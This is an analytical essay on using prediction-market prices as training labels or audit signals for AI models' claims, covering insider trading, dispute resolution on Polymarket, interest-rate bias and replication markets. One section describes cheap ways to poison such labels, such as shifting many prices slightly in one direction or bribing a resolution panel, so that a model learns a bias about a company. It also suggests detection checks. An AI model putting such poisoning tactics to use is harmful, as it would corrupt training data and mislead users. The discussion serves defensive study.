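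Traders bet most of the money after the event. According to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), about $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10. Traders bet another $7 million over the following days, while holders of the cryptocurrency that Polymarket uses for disputes argued over the answer. The Post observes that traders were by then effectively betting on how those holders would vote. The reward for getting Fabian to change his blog post had therefore become much larger than anyone could have expected when he wrote it.

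Fabian told The Washington Post that he briefly considered giving in, because the detail "doesn't really matter". He was confident that he had seen a warhead explode, but said he wouldn't normally follow up on such a minor blast. Many records of minor details are reliable partly because nobody gains by falsifying them, and a large bet gives someone a reason to do so. This could also harm developers who never use prediction markets. If a reporter did rewrite a story under pressure, the false version would go into the newspaper's archive, and a language model might later be trained on it.

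### Trading on secrets

In January 2026, hours before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an anonymous Polymarket user bet that he would lose power. The user won about $400,000. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that in April US authorities charged a member of the military with insider trading, alleging that he had used classified information to bet on the capture. Israel has had several similar cases. Fabian mentions the indictment of a military reservist and a civilian over bets on the war with Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* describes the arrest of an air force officer.

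To find out how common this was, ACDC analysed every settled market on Polymarket. It looked for "longshot" bets, in which someone spent at least $2,500 on contracts that cost 35 cents or less. If prices are right, no more than 35% of these bets should win, and fewer if many of the contracts cost well under 35 cents. Overall, 14% won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military action.

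In the hours before the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, traders placed 19 longshot bets worth $164,292 on the correct date. Eight accounts made a combined $1.8 million, even though the operation used decoy bombers to hide its timing.

The 52% figure is hard to explain without some insider trading, but it doesn't show how much there was. One military operation can settle many bets, so the winning bets aren't independent, and a few lucky guesses about a single strike could raise the average. Some winners may also have reacted quickly to news rather than traded on inside information. ACDC found that winning longshots were concentrated in the last hours before markets closed, and someone who sees reports of explosions before other traders do can still buy cheaply. ACDC also found that 18% of accounts won at least 90% of their longshot bets where a group or institution decided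 the outcome, compared with 11% where the public did. That fits insider trading better than luck, since more people know in advance what a group will decide than what the public will.

People also bet on non-military secrets. Halvorsen (2026), in *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets*, reports that 12 accounts won about $200,000 by naming the exact top five for the Ballon d'Or, football's best-known individual award. The organiser's complaint doesn't prove that anyone leaked the result.

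If insiders raise the price of a true claim from 0.10 to 0.30, the price's squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.49. A developer who trains on prices would get a better label, as it would if a chemist bet against a false claim about a compound after testing it. But the insiders' trades can harm other people. A price that jumps before a raid could warn the target, and ordinary traders lose money to the insiders. If enough of them leave, prices will contain less information about all the claims on which nobody holds a secret.

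An auditor would have more reason to worry than a developer who only wants accurate labels. If the auditor penalises only negligent falsehoods, as Evans and colleagues propose, a price that reflects classified plans would make an innocent mistake look negligent. Insiders can also tamper with the outcomes they bet on. An officer who has bet that a strike will happen before midnight has a reason to hurry it, even if that is unwise.

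### Which attack would do most damage to a label

If market prices are used as training labels, the cheapest way to corrupt training is to push many prices slightly, because the expected loss on each grows roughly with the square of the push. For a claim with a true probability of 50%, raising the price from 0.50 to 0.55 in the subsidised market described earlier (*b* = 100) ties up $10.54 but loses only about 50 cents on average if nobody corrects it. Raising it to 0.80 loses about $22 on average.

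At that rate, someone could shift the prices of 1,000 claims about one company's products five points in the same direction for about $500. Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that most of the shift would remain a week later. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, but a model can learn a consistent bias and might apply it to other claims about the company.

A developer can look for such a tilt by comparing prices with outcomes. For claims priced near 50%, it takes about 400 resolved claims to begin to distinguish a five-point bias from chance. This check works only if the resolutions are honest, so they are the most important thing to protect.

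A false resolution does more damage to each claim than a small price push, because it replaces a 0 with a 1. It also removes the penalty for pushing the price. In the same market, a manipulator who pushes a false claim to 0.80 and gets it resolved as true makes $47.00 instead of losing $91.60. Honest traders who expect the false resolution will bet on it too, so the price will be wrong even before the claim is resolved.

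Heating one thermometer corrupts only the labels that depend on it, and a tamperer would have to find a different method for each new source. The risk is greater when a developer asks a single panel to judge a sample of claims and uses market prices to predict the panel's verdicts on the rest. Anyone who could bribe or threaten that panel could bias the whole data set. A developer could make this harder by drawing different judges for each claim and keeping their names secret until the bets are settled.

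## Claims that resolve late, ambiguously or wrongly

A market can misprice a claim without manipulation if the answer is years away, and it can pay out on the wrong answer if the rules are unclear. Many of a chatbot's claims could never be officially resolved.

### Money tied up for years

Suppose a claim has a 2% chance of being true and resolves in ten years, while safe savings pay 4% a year. A dollar in the bank grows to about $1.48 in that time. A "No" contract will be worth 98 cents on average, so a trader who pays more than 0.98/1.48, or about 66 cents, would earn more by saving. "Yes" can therefore stay at about 34 cents, 17 times the 2 cents its probability implies, because correcting the price would earn traders no more than the bank pays.

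Buying "Yes" is also unprofitable unless it costs less than 0.02/1.48 dollars, or 1.4 cents. At prices between 1.4 and 34 cents, people who know the true probability have no reason to trade. If a market maker opens at 50 cents, these traders will push the price down to 34 cents and stop.

| Years until resolution | Most a buyer should pay for "No" | Highest price at which "Yes" can stay |
|---|---|---|
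| 1 | $0.94 | $0.06 |
| 3 | $0.87 | $0.13 |
| 5 | $0.81 | $0.19 |
| 10 | $0.66 | $0.34 |
| 20 | $0.45 | $0.55 |

The gap comes from the interest that traders give up, so an operator can close it by paying them that interest. If the money in a position earns 4% whether the bet wins or loses, a trader can pay up to 98 cents for "No". If it earns 3%, she can pay up to 86 cents, so "Yes" can stay as high as 14 cents. Paying interest needn't cost the operator much, because it can invest the stakes it holds. Traders could also bet shares of an index fund instead of dollars. A trader would then pay 0.98 of a share for the chance to win a whole one, and the winner would keep the fund's growth.

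Loans narrow the gap only if their interest rate is lower than what savings pay. An interest-free loan for half the purchase price raises the limit for "No" from 66 cents to 79, but a loan at 4% leaves it at 66, because the trader pays in interest what she would otherwise have earned. Letting traders pledge their contracts as collateral for other bets helps people who have run out of cash, but it narrows the gap only on the same condition.

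### What happened on Intrade

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added the cost of tying up money until a contract resolves to Manski's model of traders with fixed budgets. They found that this cost pulls prices toward 50%, because bets on favourites tie up more money. For example, when "Yes" costs 90 cents and traders want a 10% return by the time the contract resolves, a trader will buy "Yes" only if she thinks the chance is above 99%, but will buy "No" for 10 cents if she thinks it is below 89%. The required return therefore keeps out more potential buyers of "Yes" than of "No", so the price of "Yes" falls.

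They then examined 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange, that opened between 2002 and 2007. Most markets lasted more than a month. Claims priced at 20 cents came true 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents came true 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. In both political and non-political markets, the errors were larger when more than 100 days remained. This fits Le's finding that recent prices usually err most toward 50% on distant claims.

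Lost bank interest probably explains only part of this. Page and Clemen used the later half of their data to test a strategy of buying everything priced above 50 cents and selling everything below. It returned 9.55% on average, and traders would have needed a discount rate of about 25% to find it unattractive. The bias also remained even though Intrade paid a bank rate of interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that gamblers want their money back so they can bet again, and that good traders have better uses for it. A trader who makes 2% per bet earns more than 10% from five bets in a row, so a 4% payment wouldn't persuade her to wait a year.

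Their model also fails at the extremes. If savings pay 5%, nobody motivated only by profit should pay more than 95 cents for a $1 contract with a year to run, but people did. Page and Clemen suspect that some of these buyers enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message through the price. This possibility is worrying for a developer because the people still trading a claim that resolves far in the future may be the ones who care least about its accuracy.

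Prices on some distant claims have the opposite bias. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a company that asks an employee how likely it is to go bankrupt. If it can pay her only when it survives, she does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy. Bets on a global catastrophe have the same flaw, since "Yes" pays out only when money is of little use. A model trained on such prices would learn to underestimate these risks.

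### Who decides what happened

When a question on Polymarket is disputed twice, holders of the UMA token vote on the answer, with one vote per token. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), voters submit sealed choices and reveal them afterwards, the vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote "incorrectly" lose part of their stake. In practice, this means those who vote against the majority. A voter who is certain that the majority will choose the wrong answer therefore expects to lose money by voting for the right one.

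UMA's designers intend an attack to cost more than it could earn. At about 51 cents each, all UMA tokens together were worth roughly $46 million, and a single Polymarket question can attract several times that in trading. But trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, because traders buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly. Buying most of the tokens would also raise their price, and an obvious theft would then make them nearly worthless.

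But voters who already own tokens don't have to buy any. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, summarised by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. It also found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports that a prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts he held. Having a stake in the outcome is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that someone voted dishonestly.

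Kalshi avoids this conflict by making the decision itself, though traders have to trust the company. On Manifold, the user who wrote a question normally resolves it, and moderators can step in. This is cheap and quick, but the person who decides may have bet on the answer. Polymarket's method may change. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt system with "modular oracles", which could make it easier to settle claims in other ways.

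### A bitcoin sale and a suit

One Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, the company formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Someone had proposed "No" as the outcome before traders noticed the filing. Others disputed the proposal, but the market resolved to "No", according to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*.

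Some UMA holders defended the verdict by arguing that the announcement came after the deadline. The practical case for this reading is that if later evidence counted, an audit could reveal a sale a year later, so the exchange could never safely pay the people who had bet on "No". According to Coinspeaker, Polymarket took the same side in a note on the market page, writing that confirmations from outside the market's timeframe wouldn't count and that no public filing, credible report or blockchain data had confirmed a sale in time.

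Polymarket added the note only after the conflict began, when most of the roughly $80 million in trading had taken place. Two traders sued the company and its chief executive in New York on July 3. In their complaint, they say that the rules named this filing as the source for the answer, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. Coin Insider reports that a sister market with a June 30 deadline counted the filing, so the issue was the date of the evidence, not its quality.

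A developer who used the May market's title and verdict would label a true claim "false". A model that put the chance of a sale by May 31 at 95% would receive a penalty of 0.90, and an auditor might mark the statement "Strategy sold bitcoin in May 2026" as an error. Training on the full rules, including the note, would make the label correct, but the model would then learn what Polymarket accepts as proof, which isn't what most users want to know.

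An earlier dispute was about what counts as a suit. In 2025 traders bet more than $200 million on "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, recount that people proposed and disputed both answers before UMA's voters chose "No". Those who agreed pointed out that the outfit lacked traditional elements of a suit, such as a tie or a matching jacket and trousers. Traders who lost complained that a few large holders had decided the outcome, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation. No later filing could show who was right, so 0.50 might have been a more accurate training label than either verdict.

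Similar problems have come up in very different markets. Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) describes a market that stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement was "permanent". *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess that could name only one winner, although the organisers had declared two. In December 2026 a question about Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor, went to final review after two challenges. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) says the rules depend on which wallets a company called Arkham attributes to him.

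### How often this happens

The most careful count of disputes is in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026), which reconstructed Polymarket's resolutions from blockchain records up to the end of November 2025. People disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%, and 253 of those disputes came after an earlier round on the same question had failed.

On the newest version of the system, 99.8 to 99.9% of first proposals matched the final verdict in each month from September to November 2025. About 85 of some 54,800 proposals did not match, although the count omits some disputed and unsettled cases. The match rate also measures agreement with UMA's final answer rather than with the truth, so a case like the Strategy sale, where the first proposal of "No" became the final answer, would count as a success.

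Disputes have since become more common. Finance Magnates reported that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had already gone to arbitration in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Market Briefs puts the number at 230 for April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. According to Webull, Polymarket says that only 0.2% of contracts are affected. The percentages are hard to compare because some sources count challenges to a proposal and others count votes.

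For most training purposes, an error rate this low hardly matters. A developer could discard every disputed claim and lose about 1% of the data. It should also discard claims that UMA settles at 50 cents for each side, because that payout means "unknown", not half true. The model would then get less practice with vague words such as "suit" and "permanent", though users' questions contain many such words.

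Disputes seem harder to predict. The question about Zelenskyy's suit, for example, probably looked clear until he put on the jacket. Wen, Zhou and Huang gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model told them apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen, Zhou and Huang conclude that disputes arise mainly from changing facts and conflicting reports, and that unclear wording isn't decisive. The test is too weak to show that, because these models, which are no longer the strongest, may have failed to recognise unclear wording.

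The models did better once a dispute had begun. With web search, the best of them agreed with UMA's final verdict on 232 of 259 disputed markets (about 90%). This suggests that a model could cheaply replace the token vote, but not that it would be more accurate, because the study treats UMA's verdict as correct. The other 27 markets could include mistakes by the model or by UMA.

A developer also needs to save each price with the version of the rules that applied at the time, because traders who bet before a clarification were pricing a slightly different claim from those who bet after it. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, covering 1,350 questions, and most were issued before anyone had proposed an outcome. The resolution date is a poor guide to when people learned the answer, so *Whether Is Not When* (2026) dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's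 rules.

### Claims no date will settle

Other claims would remain unresolved even with perfect rules and honest judges. Lehmann's examples include claims about causal effects. A government that raises the minimum wage will never see what employment would have been without the rise, so it can't check whether the economists who advised it were right.

A conditional market may not isolate the effect of a policy. For example, traders could bet on what will happen to employment if the government raises the minimum wage, and get their money back if it doesn't. But governments may be more likely to raise the minimum wage when the economy is already strong, in which case the price reflects the strong economy as well as the effect of the policy. Asterisk reports that Metaculus tried conditional markets, but that people who want forecasts haven't adopted them and forecasters face serious technical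 barriers.

Counterfactual claims about the past are even harder to resolve. A market on what would have happened if the United States had not rescued its banks in 2008 would have to refund everyone, because the condition is already false. Historians may eventually find a letter that settles who ordered an attack, but they won't find out from any archive how much the attack contributed to a war. Evaluative claims often need a judge even when everyone has seen the same events. One disputed market listed by oraclemangle was about whether Joe Biden was "senile during the debate".

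For all of these, a developer would have to fall back on predicting a panel's verdict, with the panel judging only a random sample of claims. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the answer might not be checked. But if the panel judges one claim in a hundred, the payments on that claim have to be a hundred times larger to give forecasters the same expected reward for their effort.

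Here is how some typical statements by an AI assistant compare:

| Statement | When someone could check it | What a market offers |
|---|---|---|
| "This function sorts the list correctly." | In seconds, by running tests | Almost nothing, since the tests are cheaper |
| "You must file this form by April 15." | In minutes, by looking it up | A way to pick which statements to look up |
| "The Federal Reserve will hold rates next month." | In weeks | A good early estimate |
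| "Regulators will approve this drug by 2030." | In years | An estimate that may be too close to 50% unless stakes earn a good return |
| "The minimum wage rise cost jobs." | Never directly | A prediction of what a panel would conclude, or of what a planned study will find |
| "Without the rescue, the bank would have failed." | Never | A prediction of a panel's verdict |
| "Your essay is persuasive." | Never, except as a claim about particular readers | A prediction of how those readers would rate it |

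A single answer can contain all three kinds of claim. Suppose someone asks whether to refinance her mortgage, and the assistant replies that the average rate is 6.2%, that rates will probably fall below 5% by 2030, and that she would be wise to wait. An auditor can look up the first claim. The auditor could check the second against a market price, adjusted for the fact that traders' money is tied up for several years. The third claim, which she is most likely to act on, would need a panel of financial advisers to assess it.

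## Markets on scientific claims

Researchers have already run markets on whether published claims hold up in new experiments. The experiment settles each bet within months or a few years, so traders don't have to wait decades for scientists to agree. These markets are the closest existing test of betting on a chatbot's claims, because traders have to judge the evidence for a claim that is already in print.

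### Betting on a replication

A replication repeats a published study with new data, following the original methods as closely as possible. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 44 studies from three leading psychology journals that other teams were about to replicate. A contract paid $1 if the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original, and nothing otherwise. A result was significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

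The traders were psychologists, from graduate students to professors, who could read the original study and the plan for repeating it. Dreber and colleagues gave $100 each to 47 traders in 2012 and 45 in 2014, and barred them from betting on replications they were helping to run. The markets stayed open for two weeks and used Hanson's logarithmic market maker. A trader who put all $100 on one study could move its price from 0.50 to about 0.82.

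Teams finished 41 of the replications in time, and 16 succeeded. If a price above 0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 (71%). The same people had stated probabilities in a survey before trading, and their average answer was right about 23 of 40 (58%). Giving more weight to self-declared experts lowered that to 20. (Bets on late replications paid out at the market's own price.)

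### Six years of similar markets, and a new one

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these results with those of three later projects. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) has since added another project.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Average price |
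|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) | 0.56 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 0.75 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 0.64 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) | 0.63 |
| Those four pooled | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 0.63 |
| Classic psychology, 2026 | 28 | 16 | 18 (64%) | 18 (64%) | 0.70 |

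The economics markets had 97 traders with $50 each. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports 206 volunteers in the *Nature* and *Science* markets. Chandrashekar and colleagues had 64 traders in one round and 50 in the next, again with $50 each.

The market's 61% accuracy in economics shows no skill. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, report that every price was between 0.59 and 0.94. The market therefore predicted that all 18 studies would replicate, and it was right about the 61% that did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.30, which could easily be chance with so few studies. The survey's correlation with outcome was 0.52.

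Over the 103 pooled findings, the markets called only seven more correctly than the surveys did, which isn't a significant difference. Gordon and colleagues did find that the markets had a significantly lower average absolute error (0.384 against 0.423). But absolute error isn't a proper score. It favours extreme forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. In the 2026 study, the market's lead was fairly clear by absolute error (0.40 against 0.46) but not by Brier score (0.22 against 0.24). Forecasting the actual replication rate of 57% for every finding would have given a Brier score of about 0.245, so neither method did much better than forecasting the base rate.

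Prices were also too high on average, at 0.63 when only 49% of findings replicated. Most of the overestimate came from the high prices. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the other 72 replicated. An auditor could therefore treat a low price as a good reason to challenge a claim, but a high price as only weak support for it.

### What the traders could read off the page

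A very small p-value in the original study is a sign of stronger evidence, and anyone can look it up. Gordon and colleagues split the 103 findings at a p-value of 0.005. About 74% of the findings at or below that threshold replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. These rates imply that predicting replication only for findings at or below the threshold would have produced 75 correct predictions out of 103, the same number as the markets.

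The prices still correlated better with the outcomes than the two p-value groups did (0.58 against 0.46), because a price can distinguish a doubtful finding from a hopeless one. But that is a modest improvement for two weeks of trading by experts, and some of it may come from traders using finer differences in p-values than the two groups capture.

In one case, trading may have made forecasts less accurate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes markets that opened at a price calculated from the original p-value. The opening prices correctly predicted 76% of the outcomes, compared with 69% for the closing prices and 72% for a survey. The drop from 76% to 69% amounts to two of the 29 replications, so it could be luck, but there is no sign that traders improved on the formula.

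People without the traders' training can also use the strength of the original evidence to predict replication. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD judged whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a description alone and 67% when they also learned how strong the evidence was.

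The markets have done badly when traders had no earlier result to inspect. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a study of another US defence research programme, had 39 participants bet on 22 new hypotheses, and the market prices showed little predictive skill. The sample is small, but the result should concern a developer because many of a chatbot's claims also lack an earlier result, such as a p-value, for traders to inspect.

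### Three thousand claims, few of them tested

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted confidence scores for far more papers than researchers could replicate. In its SCORE programme, a team called Replication Markets ran prediction markets on about 3,000 claims from social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) report in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* that traders assessed about 300 claims a month, knowing that researchers would test only about 5%. *Replication Markets* (2020) explains that the team also paid survey participants using a method that doesn't require known outcomes, because most claims would never be tested.

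Before pricing any individual claims, participants forecast the overall replication rate. The average survey answer was 49% and the market's final price was 0.48. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that of the 164 papers tested, 49% replicated. This is only one forecast, but it was much more accurate than the average price of individual claims in the earlier projects. A developer could ask traders for the overall rate separately, then lower the individual prices so that their average matches it.

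The main results come from *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026), which compared the markets with a rival project called repliCATS. In repliCATS, members of small groups each gave an estimate for a claim, discussed one another's reasoning, and then gave a second estimate in private. Mody and colleagues could check both methods against only 37 high-powered replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the groups 68%, a difference of about two findings. For both methods, the chance that a finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that didn't was 0.76.

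The best version of the group forecasts reached 78%, and the best version of the market forecasts reached 76%. I wouldn't read much into the reversal. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, the project had 38 ways of combining its members' answers, and the best of 38 methods on 37 findings will look better than it is. The groups do have one practical advantage for an auditor, because participants wrote down their reasons, which a market price doesn't include.

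### Machine predictions

SCORE also funded three automated systems designed to predict human experts' assessments, one of them a market populated by bots. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched those assessments modestly well but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. A model trained to match an evaluator can evidently pick up the evaluator's general level of confidence without learning which claims are sound.

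Later systems did better. The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, ran a public contest in three rounds and gave teams the results of past replications to train on. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the 10 teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone can get by answering 50% every time. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, but only 8 of 15 did in the third, where the claims came from health research. In the second round, 78% of the claims in the top fifth of the teams' forecasts replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth.

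These figures slightly overstate the teams' performance because they use each team's best model, picked after the outcomes were known. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a consistent score below 0.20 as the standard for practical use. The 2026 psychology market scored 0.22, so it wouldn't have met that standard either, although it covered different claims.

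It isn't clear whether markets on scientific claims work best with people, bots, or both. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) compared the three in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. According to a summary on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, the bots alone predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate. The mixed market had the lowest error in sociology and political science, and people alone did best in psychology, but 30 claims spread over several fields are too few to show which is better.

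### A failed replication can leave a claim probably true

All these accuracy figures are about whether a new experiment succeeds, which isn't quite what a developer wants to know. Suppose a market correctly prices a replication, and let *q* be the probability that the claimed effect exists. Then

price = power × *q* + 0.025 × (1 − *q*),

where power is the chance that the replication detects a real effect. The 0.025 is the chance that an effect that doesn't exist turns up as significant in the right direction.

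The psychology and economics projects aimed for 90% power, at which a price of 0.50 means that *q* is about 54%. But teams calculated power from the original effect size, and published effects tend to be exaggerated. In economics, the replicated effects averaged 66% of their original size. If a real effect is two thirds as large as reported, a replication planned for 90% power detects it only about 58% of the time. A price of 0.50 then means that *q* is about 86%. Even after the replication fails, the effect is about 72% likely to exist, so a developer who labelled the claim "false" would probably be wrong.

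Dreber and colleagues made a similar calculation for their own studies, using the planned power. They put the median probability that a hypothesis was true at 9% before the first study, 56% after it, and 6% after a failed replication. For one study that failed to replicate, the probability was still 80%. Later projects used larger samples, which makes a failed replication more informative.

Whether a replication succeeds also depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen criteria to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A developer would have to pick one criterion before opening the market, and the model would learn that one. A successful replication can also mislead, because it confirms that an effect appears again but not that the original paper's explanation, which chatbots often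 repeat, is correct.

### What one label costs

The traders' starting money came to about $209 per study in the first psychology markets, $269 in economics and $204 in the 2026 study. These figures leave out staff time, the market maker's losses and the cost of the replications.

Only 31 of the 103 prices in the pooled data were reliable enough to be useful labels. These were the prices below 0.50, which were right about nine times in ten. At $200 a study, each reliable label would cost roughly $660. All of these labels identify findings that probably won't replicate, so the developer would still need another way to identify claims that are probably true.

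Surveys cost less than markets. In SCORE's opening round, Gordon and colleagues offered $960 in prizes ($80 per question) for a survey on twelve questions about replication rates and $4,320 ($360 per question) for markets on the same questions. The two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.935. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that a market's small gain in accuracy is worth the extra expense. They also caution that every survey came just before a market, so people may have answered more carefully because they were about to bet.

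Expert attention might become cheaper at scale. One trader, who finished first in six of SCORE's ten market rounds, skimmed 2,578 papers at about two and a half minutes each. The cost of replications is harder to reduce. If each replication cost $20,000, testing 5% of the claims would add an average of $1,000 to the cost of each label, several times what the traders receive.

For claims based on a published experiment, a developer would do better to start with the original p-value and sample size, which cost almost nothing to collect, and then survey a few dozen researchers about the claims that remain doubtful. A market might be worth adding for a few hundred findings that a model repeats to millions of people.

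## Paying for honest judgments when no answer is available

The Replication Markets team paid its survey participants by a method that needs no known outcome. Economists and computer scientists have proposed many such methods, and Lehmann reviews more than 25. These methods pay each person according to what other people say. A developer might use one on a claim such as "the minimum wage rise reduced employment", which no event will settle.

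### Why paying for agreement isn't enough

The simplest method is to pay people when their answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored points if they typed the same label. The game was a cheap way to label images, but Lehmann points out that it discourages expertise. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx", because a stranger probably won't know the species. Likewise, a specialist who knows that a textbook is wrong would earn more by repeating its error. Players could also agree to type the same word for every picture, so the designers matched them at random and banned some words.

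Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each reviewer gets the right impression 80% of the time. A reviewer who finds the claim sound should see a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, chance that the next reviewer will agree. A reviewer who finds it flawed should see a 32% chance that the next one will find it sound. The operator therefore treats "sound" as a 68% forecast that the next reviewer will say "sound", treats "flawed" as a 32% forecast, and pays $1 minus the squared error. A reviewer who finds the claim sound expects about 78 cents if she says so and 65 cents if she says "flawed".

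This assumes that the other reviewer is honest. If both reviewers say "sound" every time without reading anything, each earns 90 cents. Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple version of the game over many rounds. Lehmann recounts that the workers quickly settled on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than workers on a fixed fee. The game made coordination unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, which favored the fixed fee in the comparison. Later designs pay people the most when everyone is honest, but most of them need several questions per person and are harder to explain.

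### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In peer prediction, the operator has to know how often claims are flawed and how reliable reviewers are. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this by asking each person for two things, their own answer and the share of other people who will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People therefore earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A proper scoring rule separately rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

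Suppose half of all claims of some kind are flawed. When a claim is flawed, 40% of experts spot the flaw, and when it is sound, 10% think they see one anyway. By Bayes' rule, an expert who sees a flaw expects 34% of the others to report one, while an expert who doesn't see a flaw expects 22%. With a large group of honest experts, the scores come out like this:

| The claim is | Share saying "flawed" | Average prediction | Score for "flawed" | Score for "sound" |
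|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| Sound | 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

An expert who sees a flaw thinks the claim is 80% likely to be flawed. She expects to score 0.17 by answering "flawed" and −0.12 by answering "sound". An expert who sees no flaw expects 0.02 for "sound" and −0.33 for "flawed". Both expect to score higher by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own impression as evidence of what others have noticed, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do.

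A developer might want to use this rule for labelling because the surprisingly common answer is correct in both cases of the example, while a majority vote would call the claim sound each time. Prelec and colleagues (2017) found that choosing the surprisingly common answer beat majority voting on several sets of questions, but according to Lehmann, a later study found no significant improvement over majority voting.

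Few people can follow the payment formula, so most experiments have just told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works fairly well. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who faced no real donation said they would give away 77% of their earnings. When people were told that honesty would earn the most, the figure fell to 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. This is evidence that the announcement works, but it is little evidence about the formula. The announcement also isn't strictly true, because honest answers earn the most only if other people are honest too. A developer who used the same raters for years might therefore lose their trust.

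### A market settled by its last trader

The self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose collects reports one at a time. The operator posts an opening probability. Each trader sees all the earlier reports, adds what she knows, and replaces the current probability with her own. After every report there is a small, fixed chance that the market closes. The last report, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome, and a trader who moved the probability from *p* to *q* receives

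*b* × [*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

This is Hanson's logarithmic rule with the last report, *r*, in place of the usual outcome of 0 or 1. With *b* = 100 dollars, a trader who raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 earns $16.70 if the last report is 0.80 and loses $17.19 if it is 0.40. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead. An operator who wants to score about 20 traders and pay flat fees to five would give the market a 1 in 25 chance of closing after each report.

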